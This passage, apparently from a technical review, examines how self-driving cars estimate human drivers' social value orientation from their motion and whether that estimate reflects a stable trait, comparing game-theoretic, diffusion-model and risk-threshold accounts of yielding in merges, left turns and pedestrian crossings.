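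Suppose again that a computer drives Ana's car, which needs 6 metres more room to pull in ahead of Ben. Over the next second, Ben can fall back by $b$ metres compared with holding his speed. His penalty for this is $b^2$, and Ana's penalty for the room still missing is $(6-b)^2$. If her car keeps to its plan, solving the game only requires finding Ben's best response. He minimises $b^2 + \lambda(6-b)^2$, so he falls back by $6\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ metres.

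The car considers social weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, gives them equal probabilities at the start, and uses a $\sigma$ of 1 metre. Ben falls back by 2.4 metres.

| Candidate weight | Predicted | Distance from what Ben did | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 2.4 m | 0.056 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2 m | 0.4 m | 0.923 | 51% |
| 1 | 3 m | 0.6 m | 0.835 | 46% |

The estimated weight is 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The car still needs 3.6 metres, and it uses this weight to predict that Ben will fall back another 1.5 metres in the next second. If he falls back 1.7 metres, the car multiplies the old probabilities by the new likelihoods and rescales the results. This gives a probability of 1% that Ben is selfish, and 49% and 50% for the other two candidates, which the car can't tell apart.

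Its confidence depends on $\sigma$, which an engineer has to choose or fit. With a $\sigma$ of half a metre, the probability of a selfish Ben would have dropped below 0.001% after the first second. The result also depends on the costs the car assumes for Ben.

Schwarting and colleagues also describe a second likelihood, based on the maximum-entropy formula used for fitting. It measures how close the driver's actual path is to optimal under each candidate, so a deviation that hardly affects the driver's reward barely lowers the likelihood, however large it is in metres. For Ben's first second, this likelihood would give probabilities of 0.2%, 58% and 42%.

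### Averaging weights or averaging predictions

A single average weight works well when neighbouring candidates predict similar behaviour. But suppose Ben is equally likely to be selfish and close the gap or altruistic and brake. The average describes a moderately considerate driver who eases off a little, which neither the selfish nor the altruistic driver would do.

Li and colleagues avoid this by keeping all the probabilities and averaging the predictions:

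$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{observations}) = \sum_k p_k\, P(\text{path} \mid \text{candidate } k).$$

The candidates also differ in personal preferences. A driver can be altruistic, prosocial, egoistic or competitive, and can put weight on headway, travel time, low effort or a mixture of these. Combining seven such weightings with the prosocial, egoistic and competitive categories gives 21 candidates, and the altruistic driver, whose own preferences don't matter, makes 22. The car can therefore attribute a wide gap to a preference for headway as well as to concern for others.

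Each candidate assigns a probability to up to 225 possible manoeuvres. When the observed driver moves, the method adds up these probabilities, giving more weight to manoeuvres whose first step matches the movement. A choice that is unlikely under a candidate therefore lowers that candidate's probability without ruling it out. To save time, Li and colleagues have each modelled driver average over everything the other cars might do instead of solving for an equilibrium.

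Li and colleagues tested the method on 6,774 trajectories from highD. After observing a driver for between 1 and 18 seconds, it predicted positions up to 9 seconds ahead with a mean error below 4 metres. Longer observation reduced the largest errors and made accuracy more consistent. They did not run the same test with the social categories removed, so the improvement could come entirely from learning drivers' personal preferences.

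### What the car can learn before, during and after a merge

The candidates in the example predict different behaviour only because Ana's car needs room. If it needs $r$ metres, a driver with a social weight of $\lambda$ falls back by $r\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. When $r$ is 6, the predictions for weights of 0 and 1 are 3 metres apart. If Ben did exactly what the weight of 1 predicts, the observation would favour that weight over a weight of 0 by a factor of 90. When $r$ is 0.6, the predictions are 30 centimetres apart and the factor is 1.05. When the car needs no room, every candidate predicts the same path, so Ben's driving provides no evidence about his concern for others.

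Schwarting and colleagues simulated a merge in which the other driver had an SVO of 80°, close to pure altruism. At first the cars hardly affected each other, and the estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain. It converged quickly on the true value as the self-driving car approached the end of its lane. After the merge, the uncertainty grew again and the estimate drifted away from 80°. Zhao and colleagues got a similar result in a simulated left turn. Their estimates for a competitive driver at −45° and a cooperative one at 45° started at zero, soon settled near the true values, and faded once one car passed the point where the paths crossed.

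An estimator that only multiplied probabilities together would keep its last estimate after the drivers separated. Some methods instead rely on recent movements to follow a driver whose behaviour changes. *Intention Communication and Hypothesis Likelihood in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2022) starts the game from the situation a fixed number of steps ago, solves it under each hypothesis about the drivers, and compares the solutions with the positions measured since. Such a method can no longer estimate the social weight reliably when the recent steps contain no interaction.

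The car therefore has the least information about Ben when it must decide whether to try merging. Trying can provide the missing information. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a self-driving car began to merge behind another vehicle before it could tell whether that vehicle's driver would yield. The driver, simulated as altruistic, slowed down to help. Within 5.5 seconds, the car had identified the driver as altruistic, broken off its first attempt and merged ahead. Li and colleagues describe the first attempt as a way to test the other driver's intention, but the car's reward covered only collisions and travel time, so the information was a by-product of trying to merge.

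### Left turns in Shanghai

Zhao and colleagues tested their estimator on real drivers at an intersection in Shanghai where cars turning left must cross oncoming traffic. They filmed it from a nearby building for 100 minutes during the afternoon rush. They paired each left-turning car with the leading oncoming car at each moment, which gave them 613 one-on-one encounters. The recordings contain only 210 left turns, so many of the turning drivers appear more than once.

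At every time step, the model predicted both cars' paths over the next 1.2 seconds. With the IPV estimate, the mean distance between predicted and actual positions was 9.0% lower than without it, and the error at the end of the 1.2 seconds was 14.5% lower. The larger improvement at the end is consistent with the estimate capturing how hard drivers brake or accelerate, because the effect on their position grows with time. The test doesn't show whether the improvement keeps growing over the several seconds that a left turn takes.

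Zhao and colleagues describe the baseline as the same model without the estimation. If the baseline gave every driver an IPV of zero, the starting value for their estimates, it assumed that drivers ignore the risk of a collision. Some of the improvement would then come from modelling drivers as avoiding each other, which a selfish model with an ordinary safety term would also do. A fixed IPV fitted to all the drivers would be a stricter baseline.

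The researchers also calibrated the other parameters of the utility function on the Shanghai recordings. Both versions of the model presumably benefited from this, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. But the gain might be smaller at an intersection that wasn't in the recordings.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the estimates depend on the choice of utility function, using one encounter in which an oncoming driver slowed down and a left-turning driver went first. They estimated the IPVs again with two altered functions. One replaced distance travelled with a penalty for deviating from the speed limit, and the other added a penalty for jerk. After recalibration, both produced estimates that rose and fell as the originals did, though with different precision.

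This is modest support for the trend within that encounter, but it does not show whether an IPV of, say, 20° would stay at 20°, or even stay positive, under another utility function. All three functions counted avoiding a collision as a group reward, so the comparison did not test the main alternative, that drivers keep apart for their own safety.

### An SVO estimate inside a diffusion model

The methods described so far put the estimated weight into a game and solve the game to predict what the driver will do. SocialTraj, a system by Zhou and colleagues, instead gives the weight to a neural network that has learned from recordings how cars move. The system observes a vehicle for three seconds and predicts its path over the next five.

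It first estimates the driver's SVO by Bayesian IRL. Ordinary IRL returns the reward function that fits best, while the Bayesian version gives a probability to every candidate. The system starts with a bell-shaped distribution over SVO angles and updates it with each new stretch $\tau_k$ of the driver's path:

$$p_k(\varphi) \propto p_{k-1}(\varphi)\, P(\tau_k \mid \varphi).$$

The likelihood comes from the maximum-entropy formula, with a Laplace approximation for the integral. The system then draws 200 angles from the updated distribution and uses their average as its estimate.

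The second stage is the diffusion model. During training, Zhou and colleagues take a recorded path $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\varepsilon.$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 200, $a_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0, so the path gradually disappears. The network learns to identify the noise in the mixture. To make a prediction, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step until a path remains. At every step it also receives the vehicle's recent movements, the SVO estimate and the self-driving car's planned path. Different SVO angles drawn from the distribution lead to different predicted paths, so uncertainty about the driver's SVO carries over into the prediction.

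Zhou and colleagues removed these inputs or held them constant to see how much each one contributed. The table gives the average error over five seconds and the error at the end, in metres.

| Inputs besides recent movements | NGSIM, average | NGSIM, final | highD, average | highD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Estimated SVO | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Planned path, SVO fixed at 0° | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
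| Planned path, SVO fixed at 45° | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Planned path, SVO fixed at 90° | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Planned path and estimated SVO | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

These errors are small partly because they are measured for whichever of several predicted paths is closest to the real one. Varied predictions do better on this measure, and the range of SVO angles helps to vary them.

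Adding only the SVO estimate reduced the average error by 22% on both datasets. When the network already had the planned path, replacing a fixed SVO of 45° with the estimate reduced the average error by 10% on NGSIM and 14% on highD, or 3 to 4 centimetres. The difference between the first and last rows also includes improvements that come from the planned path.

Even these smaller gains may be overstated. A constant angle contains no information about the driver, so if Zhou and colleagues had retrained the network for each fixed angle, all three versions should have performed about equally well. But the versions' average errors on NGSIM ranged from 0.31 to 0.36 metres. This suggests that the network had learned to rely on estimated angles and was then given misleading fixed ones, which could make it less accurate than a network that had never had an SVO input.

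The comparison without a planned path avoids this problem, but its SVO estimate comes from the same three seconds of movement that the network already receives, so it can't add new information about the driver. The reward formula may help by supplying useful assumptions about driving, and the estimator's extra attention layers may help by picking out the most informative moments in the driver's path. Giving the network those layers without an SVO formula would separate the two effects.

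One of the paper's examples makes it doubtful that the estimate measures kindness. In a merge on Interstate 80, a vehicle held a steady 7 metres per second while a faster car prepared to pull into its lane. The slow driver's estimated SVO rose to about 135°, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as strong altruism. But in their formula, this angle puts a weight of −0.71 on the driver's own reward, so the driver would want to be worse off. Slow traffic ahead is a more plausible reason for the low speed. The estimate could still improve predictions if the network mainly used it as a sign that this vehicle was likely to stay slow.

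### Predictors trained directly on trajectories

A large enough network could learn to recognise yielding from trajectories alone. If drivers who ease off early usually go on to open a gap, the network can learn that pattern without estimating how much each driver cares about others. An explicit social weight would then help mainly when training data are scarce or an encounter is unlike those in the data, because assumptions about what drivers want could make up for missing examples.

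SocialTraj doesn't settle whether an SVO estimate would improve a large predictor, because Zhou and colleagues did not add one to such a predictor and compare it with the same predictor trained on trajectories alone. They trained SocialTraj on a desktop computer with one graphics card and tested it against six systems published between 2016 and 2023. On NGSIM, its typical error five seconds ahead was 2.85 metres, compared with 3.33 metres for the best of those systems.

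*SILM* (2025) offers a closer comparison. It predicts the paths of several road users together, and it compares results with and without a module for their "subjective intent". The module lowered the average error of the best of six predictions by 32% on Argoverse 2 and 10% on nuScenes, two public datasets recorded by self-driving research cars, and by 37% on a third dataset, CAIC-TP. A module that represents motives can therefore improve a trajectory predictor. But intent covers much more than concern for others, including where a driver wants to go, so these results don't isolate the effect of a social weight either.

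A model can also adapt to individual drivers without any social term. Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues (2020) did this with the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front. They estimated each driver's parameters with a particle filter, which keeps a large set of candidate values, discards those that fit poorly and copies those that fit well. On two sets of real recordings, the adapted model captured differences between drivers and produced paths without collisions. A test of a social weight in a large predictor could use such parameters for its selfish version.

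The test should also repeat the comparison with increasing amounts of training data. If the advantage of including the social weight shrank towards zero, the network would be learning the same patterns by itself. If the advantage persisted, particularly in rare encounters, the explicit formula would be adding something that more recordings did not.

Engineers may want an explicit weight even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because they can set it by hand, as Tian and colleagues do with the social angle in their generated traffic. A network that has learned about yielding only implicitly has no such setting unless its designers add one.

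## Is the estimated social weight a stable trait of the driver?

The social weights that researchers infer from traffic differ with the driver's role and can change within a single encounter. This makes them much less stable than social value orientation (SVO), which psychologists treat as a personality trait. People's answers to questions about dividing money stay fairly stable for months. If a driver's social weight were also part of their personality, a car could reuse its estimate from one merge in the next, and a questionnaire might predict how the person drives.

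### Measuring SVO with money choices

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the slider measure, a questionnaire with six choices about dividing money with a stranger. In one of them, the options range from 85 units each to 100 for the person choosing and 50 for the stranger. A selfish person takes the 100, while someone who wants equal shares or the largest total picks 85 each.

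If $\bar A_s$ is the average amount the person keeps over the six choices and $\bar A_o$ is the average amount the stranger gets, the score is

$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar A_o - 50}{\bar A_s - 50}\right).$$

Someone who always picks the most equal division keeps about 82 on average and gives about 75, for a score of 37°. Scores above 57.15° count as altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic (the psychologists' word for egoistic), and those below −12.04° as competitive.

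The score is an angle, but not the angle $\varphi$ from the driving formula. The six choices don't cover all directions evenly, so a perfect altruist scores 61° instead of 90°, and a perfectly competitive person −16° instead of −45°. The slider also distinguishes poorly between people who put different fixed weights on the stranger's money. Social weights of 0.1 and 0.4 lead to the same six choices and a score of about 8°, and any weight between 0.43 and 1 gives a score of about 37°. So even if SVO were perfectly stable, a car given Ben's score could only narrow his social weight down to a wide range.

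The older triple dominance measure sorts people into types without giving a score. It has nine questions with three options each, such as 480 points for each person, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. Competitive people choose the last option, giving up 60 points compared with the second to be further ahead. The measure assigns a type to anyone who chooses the same kind of option at least six times.

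*Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) compared the two questionnaires using answers from 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions.

| Questionnaire | Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider measure | 55.8% | 41.6% | 2.7% |
| Triple dominance measure | 53.9% | 32.4% | 13.7% |

The second row leaves out 1,349 people whose answers were too mixed for the triple dominance measure to classify. Among the other 6,672, the two questionnaires agreed on a person's type 69.6% of the time. Given how common each type was, they would agree about 44% of the time by chance. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46.

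Some of the disagreement is noise, since people don't answer even the same questionnaire the same way twice. Liu and colleagues estimate that this limits the expected agreement to about 80%. Much of the remaining disagreement has to do with the choices offered. Only two of the slider's six choices separate people who want more for themselves from people who want more than the other person. Of the 913 people the triple dominance measure classified as competitive, the slider classified 532 as individualistic, 215 as prosocial and only 166 as competitive.

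### How stable the answers are

Earlier studies had mostly repeated the slider measure after only a week, and with students. In *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) gave it to 495 people from a representative Dutch panel every month from January to June 2021. About two thirds were prosocial, and nearly all the others were individualistic. Scores clustered near 8° and 35°, which are roughly the scores people with a fixed social weight would get.

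Scores from any two months correlated at between 0.66 and 0.84, and the correlation was lowest between January and June. Among the 230 people with usable answers in all six months, the intraclass correlation was 0.78, so lasting differences between people accounted for about 78% of the variation in scores. The rest came from changes over time and careless or inconsistent answers. With a standard deviation of 13° across all scores, this implies that a typical person's score varied by about 6° around their own average. On average, about 12% of people changed type from one month to the next, most often those whose scores were close to a boundary between types.

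These figures depend partly on whom the researchers included. They excluded about 14% of the responses as too inconsistent to interpret. A stricter filter raised the intraclass correlation to 0.90 but left only 103 people.

The choices were also hypothetical, whereas a driver who brakes for a stranger actually loses time. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues cite a study from Argentina in which the correlation after a week was 0.75 without money at stake but only 0.35 with it, though the group with money at stake had just 62 people. Murphy and colleagues, however, paid out some of their participants' choices by lottery and found a correlation of 0.92 among 46 people after a week.

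A stable score may predict behaviour only weakly. Murphy and colleagues had another 100 people complete the slider and then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. The correlation between score and cooperation was 0.24, so the score accounted for about 6% of the variation in cooperation. The slider and the game both involved money, and people played the game soon after completing the slider. A merge has much less in common with the slider, so the link with driving could easily be weaker.

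### The weight on the road

Researchers estimate a driver's angle in traffic by choosing the value that best reproduces the driver's movements. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers look more competitive than others. This is hard to explain by a fixed trait, because the same person is a merging driver when joining the highway and a non-merging driver a minute later. Unless competitive people are especially likely to use on-ramps, the difference must come from the situation.

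The estimate can also change during one encounter. In one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, a driver on the highway looked egoistic at first and left too little room for a car trying to merge. About three seconds later, the driver dropped back and the estimate became more prosocial. Once the other car was in, the driver closed the gap and looked egoistic again. This last change is the least informative, because the estimates become unreliable when two cars stop affecting each other.

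Across all 92 merges, letting the angle change during a merge reduced the squared prediction error by 8% compared with the best fixed angle for that merge. The fixed angle alone accounted for about two thirds of the total improvement over the selfish game. This does not show that the angle is a trait of the driver, because Schwarting and colleagues chose a new fixed angle for every merge. The angle could reflect the speed of the traffic or the length of ramp remaining as easily as the driver's character.

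Zhao and colleagues estimated interaction preference values (IPVs) for drivers at the Shanghai intersection, where oncoming cars have priority over those turning left. The table gives the mean values in radians, with degrees in brackets. The head start is how much sooner the turning car would have reached the crossing point if both cars had kept their initial speeds.

| What the turning driver did | Turning driver's IPV | Oncoming driver's IPV | Turning driver's head start |
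|---|---|---|---|
| Waited | 0.19 (11°) | 0.02 (1°) | −5.6 s |
| Went first, cooperatively | 0.27 (15°) | 0.06 (3°) | 2.8 s |
| Went first, competitively | −0.34 (−19°) | −0.03 (−2°) | 3.5 s |

Oncoming drivers who used their right of way had an average IPV close to zero, so in the model they left it to the turning driver to avoid a collision. Turning drivers who waited looked more cooperative, but those in the cooperative group who went first had an even higher average IPV. A high IPV therefore doesn't necessarily mean a driver gave way.

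Zhao and colleagues report that the turning drivers who went first fell into two groups. The averages in the table come from splitting these drivers at an IPV of zero, which would produce one positive and one negative average even if there were no distinct groups. The cooperative drivers also took a straighter path through the turn. In the model this is considerate because it moves the point where the paths cross away from the oncoming car, but a driver might take the same path out of habit or to save time.

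### A changing preference or a record of the situation

These results could mean that people's concern for others really does change with the circumstances. Ana may care about other drivers on a quiet road and stop caring when she nears the end of the ramp. This is plausible because the players in Charness and Rabin's money games became much less generous towards someone who had just treated them badly.

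The other reading is that the estimate reflects the driver's role, priority and timing, while the preference itself may stay the same. Researchers usually assume that drivers share the same rewards. In an earlier example, this assumption made three equally considerate drivers look different, and it can also make one driver seem to change. Suppose Ana has a constant social weight of 0.5 and Ben would again like a gap of 20 metres. With plenty of ramp left, Ana's selfish choice would be 10 metres, as the researcher assumes, so the estimate is correct. Near the end of the ramp, her selfish choice would be 3 metres, so she leaves 8.7. The researcher, who still assumes 10 metres, estimates a weight of −0.12, or an SVO of about −7°, and reports that she has become slightly competitive.

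Something similar could explain the driver who dropped back in Schwarting and colleagues' example. Suppose making room lowers Ben's own reward by 1, and he puts a weight of 0.4 on Ana's benefit. Early on, the gap is worth 1 to her because she can still wait for another one, so Ben doesn't brake ($0.4 \times 1 < 1$). When the ramp is nearly over, the gap is worth 4 to her, so he does ($0.4 \times 4 > 1$). A model that valued the gap at 2 throughout would infer a weight below 0.5 at first and above 0.5 later, although Ben's actual weight stayed at 0.4.

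The Shanghai results fit the second reading better. The IPVs are closely related to which driver has priority and to the head start. The oncoming driver has priority before either driver does anything, and the head start depends on where the cars happen to be when they meet. Turning drivers in the competitive group had a longer head start than those in the cooperative group, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.07). The safety margin when the cars crossed did not differ significantly between the groups. Drivers may therefore look competitive mainly when the situation lets them compete safely.

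Zhao and colleagues tested this in simulation. With a head start of 2.5 seconds, a competitive turning car collided with the oncoming one, while a cooperative car did not. With 3.5 seconds, both types got through and made similar progress, but the competitive car left a shorter gap. So competitiveness gained the driver almost nothing in the model. The researchers suggest that real drivers act competitively to show they won't give way, which would make the behavior a signal rather than evidence of a wish to do better than the other person.

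They also describe a turning driver whose IPV changed in this way. An oncoming car slowed down although it would have reached the crossing point first. The turning driver accelerated, which the model classified as competitive. Once the gap was safe, the driver slowed to a more careful speed, which the model classified as cooperative. An observer might say that the driver promptly accepted the other driver's offer to yield and then took care near the other car. Neither action requires a change in how much the driver cared about the other person.

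Across the recordings, two drivers were never both strongly competitive in the same encounter. If IPV were a fixed trait and drivers met at random, some such pairs should occur unless strongly competitive drivers were very rare. Drivers seem to adjust to each other instead. The estimator may contribute to this pattern, because when two determined drivers meet, one usually has to brake, and braking makes that driver look cooperative.

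None of this rules out a stable trait. Everyone might look more competitive on a ramp, while the drivers who are most considerate there are also the most considerate elsewhere. To test this, researchers would have to observe the same drivers in several roles and check whether they stay in the same order when ranked by considerateness. The Shanghai recordings allow a limited version of this test, since a turning driver met about three oncoming drivers on average. Zhao and colleagues could check whether a driver's IPV with one oncoming car predicts the value with the next, but they don't report this. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because it could come from a temporary state, such as being in a hurry, that lasts through both encounters.

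### Questionnaires and behaviour on the road

A more direct test is to compare people's questionnaire scores with how they negotiate with another road user. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Who goes first?*, did this with 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians. Each driver sat in a driving simulator linked to a room where a pedestrian walked across a projected road, so the two could react to each other in real time. Each pair met 40 times, at crossings with and without zebra markings. The car was between 3 and 7 seconds away when a tone signalled the pedestrian to step up to the kerb. Both participants completed the slider measure afterwards.

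The difference between the pedestrian's and driver's SVO scores did not predict who went first (p = 0.74). Each extra second before the car's arrival multiplied the odds that the pedestrian went first by about 6, and removing the zebra markings divided them by about 160. The odds rose by an estimated 7% for each 10° increase in the pedestrian's score relative to the driver's, although a more considerate pedestrian should go first less often. The 95% confidence interval for this estimate runs from a decrease of about a third to an increase of about 70%, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

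SVO did predict how quickly pedestrians stepped off the kerb when they went first. Those with higher scores relative to the driver took longer, by about 0.2 seconds for every 10° of difference (p = 0.04). Kalantari and colleagues tested four outcomes, so this could be a chance result.

After accounting for the measured factors, about 43% of the remaining variation in who went first came from consistent differences between pairs. Something about these people, or the routine each pair settled into over 40 meetings, was fairly stable, but the difference in their SVO scores didn't capture it.

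The study may have been a poor test of SVO for other reasons. The researchers told both participants to imagine that they were late for an important meeting, which could have made considerate people act selfishly. There may also be a problem with the SVO scores. *Cross or Wait?* (Zhang, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) uses the same data and reports scores from 44° to 78°, although the slider's standard formula can't give more than 61.39°. Either the scores are wrong, and the lack of a link between them and behaviour is little evidence about SVO, or everyone in the study was prosocial or altruistic, and there were no selfish people to compare them with.

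Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on the traffic conditions and the ages, genders and questionnaire scores of both people in each encounter. It predicted 90.2% of the pedestrians' decisions correctly, compared with 85.8% for a simpler model based on the original analysis. However, they split the encounters at random into training and test data, so the same pairs appeared in both. The network could have used the ages and scores to identify a pair and predict from its usual behaviour. A logistic regression with the same inputs, which is less able to do this, predicted only 85.9% correctly.

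Crossing the road on foot also differs from merging because a pedestrian risks serious injury, while a driver mostly risks a delay. No published study appears to have had two drivers complete an SVO questionnaire and then merge or turn across each other's path. Without one, nobody knows whether the angle inferred from a person's driving is related to the angle inferred from their choices about money.

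The most recent evidence on drivers concerns speeding, which puts others at risk but doesn't involve negotiating with them. In *Social values behind the wheel*, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) surveyed drivers in the West Midlands of England, Athens and Valencia about how likely they were to speed in various urban situations. In the West Midlands, risky attitudes and habits were less strongly linked to speeding among more prosocial drivers, who also responded more to traffic and road design. In Athens, a prosocial orientation mainly strengthened the link between a general tendency to speed and reported speeding in these situations. The results for Valencia were more limited. The drivers described their own speeding, so some of these patterns may reflect what they were willing to admit. Even so, the same questionnaire score was related to reported driving differently in each place,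 so a single conversion from SVO to driving behaviour is unlikely to work everywhere.

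## Explanations of yielding that need no concern for others

Where two lanes join, the cars' positions and speeds often determine who goes first, so a driver who drops back may only be doing what almost anyone would do in the same situation. Several models reproduce yielding from timing, perceived risk or expectations about the other person, without giving any weight to that person's outcome.

### Who goes first when neither driver has priority

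Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had nine pairs of people merge on a simulated road. Each pair sat in the same room, separated by a screen and wearing noise-cancelling headsets, so they could communicate only through the motion of their cars. They saw the road from above and controlled only the accelerator and brake. Each merge began in a 50-metre tunnel, where they could watch both cars but not control them. After the tunnel, they had 50 metres to settle who would go first before the lanes joined.

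The researchers told participants to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and told them that neither car had the right of way. The steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from the initial speed, and after a collision both drivers had to wait 20 seconds. In every trial, the cars would have collided if neither driver had reacted. The projected headway, meaning how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both kept their speed, was 0, 2 or 4 metres. Either both cars started at 10 metres per second, or one started at 9.6 and the other at 10.4. Each pair of drivers completed 11 combinations of headway and speed ten times, giving 990 merges in total, of which 28 ended in a collision.

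When neither car had an advantage, each driver went first about half the time. In five of the other ten combinations, the same car went first in every collision-free merge for all nine pairs. A sixth had a single exception, and in the other four one car went first in a large majority of merges. In the fitted regression, each extra metre of projected headway multiplied a driver's odds of going first by about 3.2. For the same projected headway, being 0.8 metres per second faster divided the odds by about 15. This is plausible because a faster car that would reach the merge point at the same time as a slower one has to approach from behind it.

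Siebinga and colleagues therefore warn against inferring drivers' character from the order in which cars merge. Their example is *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2022), which called highway drivers "courteous" if they slowed down to let a merging car in and "rude" if they overtook it first. In recorded traffic, many of the "rude" drivers may have overtaken just because they were further ahead.

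The experiment doesn't show that people are selfish, though. Suppose Ana's projected headway is 4 metres and the cars are 4.5 metres long. If Ana goes first, the drivers together need to add only half a metre of separation. If Ben goes first, they need to add 8.5 metres. Two selfish drivers would probably let Ana go, and so would two drivers who wanted to minimise their combined effort.

The drivers also tended to hold the pedal still for a while and then change it abruptly, so graphs of their speed consist of straight lines with sharp corners. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep to it until it stops working, which psychologists call satisficing. This is a problem for the Laplace approximation used to fit the courtesy term, because it treats the control value at every tenth of a second as close to optimal. A driver who has decided to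 brake steadily for a second will often be braking slightly too much or too little, and the difference may appear in the fit as a preference. However, a dislike of moving the pedal could produce the same straight lines, so the finding is stronger evidence against continuous replanning than against cost functions in general.

### Acting when the risk gets too high

The same researchers built a model on this idea. In *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) propose that each driver has a plan, reads the other car's motion as a signal of what it will do next, and changes the plan only when the risk of a collision exceeds a personal threshold. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) develops the model in detail and compares it with the 990 merges.

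A modelled driver plans a constant acceleration over the next six seconds by minimising

$$c = \sum_t \big[(v_t - v_d)^2 + a_t^2\big],$$

where $v_t$ is the speed at time $t$, $v_d$ is the desired speed and $a_t$ is the acceleration. The formula has no term for the other driver, or even for a collision. Safety enters through a separate calculation. From the other car's position, its acceleration over the last four seconds and a noisy impression of its speed, the driver forms a probability distribution over where that car will be at each moment. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap. Erratic driving by the other car widens the distribution.

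If the risk exceeds the driver's upper threshold, the driver looks for the cheapest acceleration that brings it well below a lower threshold. Once the risk has stayed below the lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver returns to normal driving. The upper threshold is

$$\rho = \theta + \lambda_1\,\Delta p + \lambda_2\,\Delta v + \lambda_3\,\Delta p\,\Delta v,$$

where $\theta$ is the driver's own tolerance for risk, and $\Delta p$ and $\Delta v$ say how far ahead and how much faster than the other car the driver is. The $\lambda$ terms stand for traffic rules and customs, such as the expectation that the driver behind should prevent a collision. They are the same for everyone and turned out to be small. At equal speeds, a driver who is 4 metres ahead tolerates a collision probability only about 0.02 higher than the driver behind. Personal tolerances ranged more widely, from 0.49 to 0.74.

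Such differences can look like differences in kindness. Suppose Ana brakes when the risk reaches 0.5 and Ben when it reaches 0.6. As they approach the merge, the risk rises to 0.5 and Ana brakes. The risk then falls, so Ben never brakes, and an observer would call Ana considerate and Ben selfish. If Ana then meets Carla, who brakes at 0.4, Carla brakes first and Ana looks selfish. Ana's threshold hasn't changed, and none of the three drivers cares about the others.

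The simulated drivers behaved much like the real ones in several respects:

| Measure | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 990 merges | 28 | 29 |
| Average gap at the merge point | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |
| Effect of projected headway on who goes first | Strong | Similar |
| Effect of relative speed on who goes first | Strong | Weaker |
| Speed traces | Straight lines with sharp corners | Similar |

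The model also reproduced how the two drivers in a pair divided the adjustments between them. In one pair, the left driver made nearly all of them, and the fitted tolerances were 0.49 for the left driver and 0.63 for the right. The model predicted less accurately which pairs left larger gaps in which situations. Modelled drivers also occasionally came to a complete stop after both had started braking, which the human drivers never did.

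Siebinga and colleagues estimated each driver's thresholds from the change in speed during the first second after the tunnel. The later gaps and the final order therefore partly test the model, but they come from the same merges that supplied the thresholds, and the researchers had tuned some of the model's other settings to the data by hand. In the journal version, *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024), they argue that a model which captures decisions, gaps and pedal use together probably describes the underlying mechanisms. The model certainly shows that a social weight isn't necessary to produce this behaviour. To show that risk thresholds explain it better, they would have had to fit a model with a social weight to the same merges, with as many parameters for each driver.

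### Braking harder than necessary

Drivers who stop for a pedestrian often brake harder than they need to and stop well short of the crossing. This looks considerate, since it lets the pedestrian see that it is safe to go. In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that a driver who wants only to get moving again would brake in the same way.

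Markkula and colleagues started from five habits that researchers had observed in real traffic. Drivers stop short when yielding and speed up when they don't intend to yield. Pedestrians hesitate before crossing in front of a car, whether or not it is yielding (counted as two habits), and start to cross before a yielding car has stopped completely. The team built models of increasing complexity and searched each model's plausible settings for ones that reproduced these habits.

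The simplest model looked half a second ahead and chose the action with the best immediate payoff. The payoff rewarded progress and penalised effort, being on a collision course, and ignoring someone else's priority. The table lists the main steps that followed.

| What the model includes | Habits it can reproduce |
|---|---|
| Immediate payoffs | Hesitating in front of a yielding car, crossing before it stops |
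| Immediate payoffs and guesses about the other's intentions | In some versions, also hesitating before a gap in front of a car that isn't yielding |
| Long-term payoffs and anticipation of how the other will respond | The first two habits, stopping short and, to a modest extent, speeding up |
| The same with noisy perception | All five |

A driver who looks only half a second ahead has no reason to brake more than necessary, but one who looks further ahead can see that the worst outcome is for both driver and pedestrian to wait. Braking harder makes crossing more attractive to the pedestrian, who then sets off and clears the road sooner. The model produces this extra braking only if the driver both looks further ahead and anticipates the pedestrian's response.

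Noise in a pedestrian's estimate of when a car will arrive explains the remaining hesitation. Slightly overestimating the time is much more dangerous than slightly underestimating it, so a selfish pedestrian who is unsure slows down.

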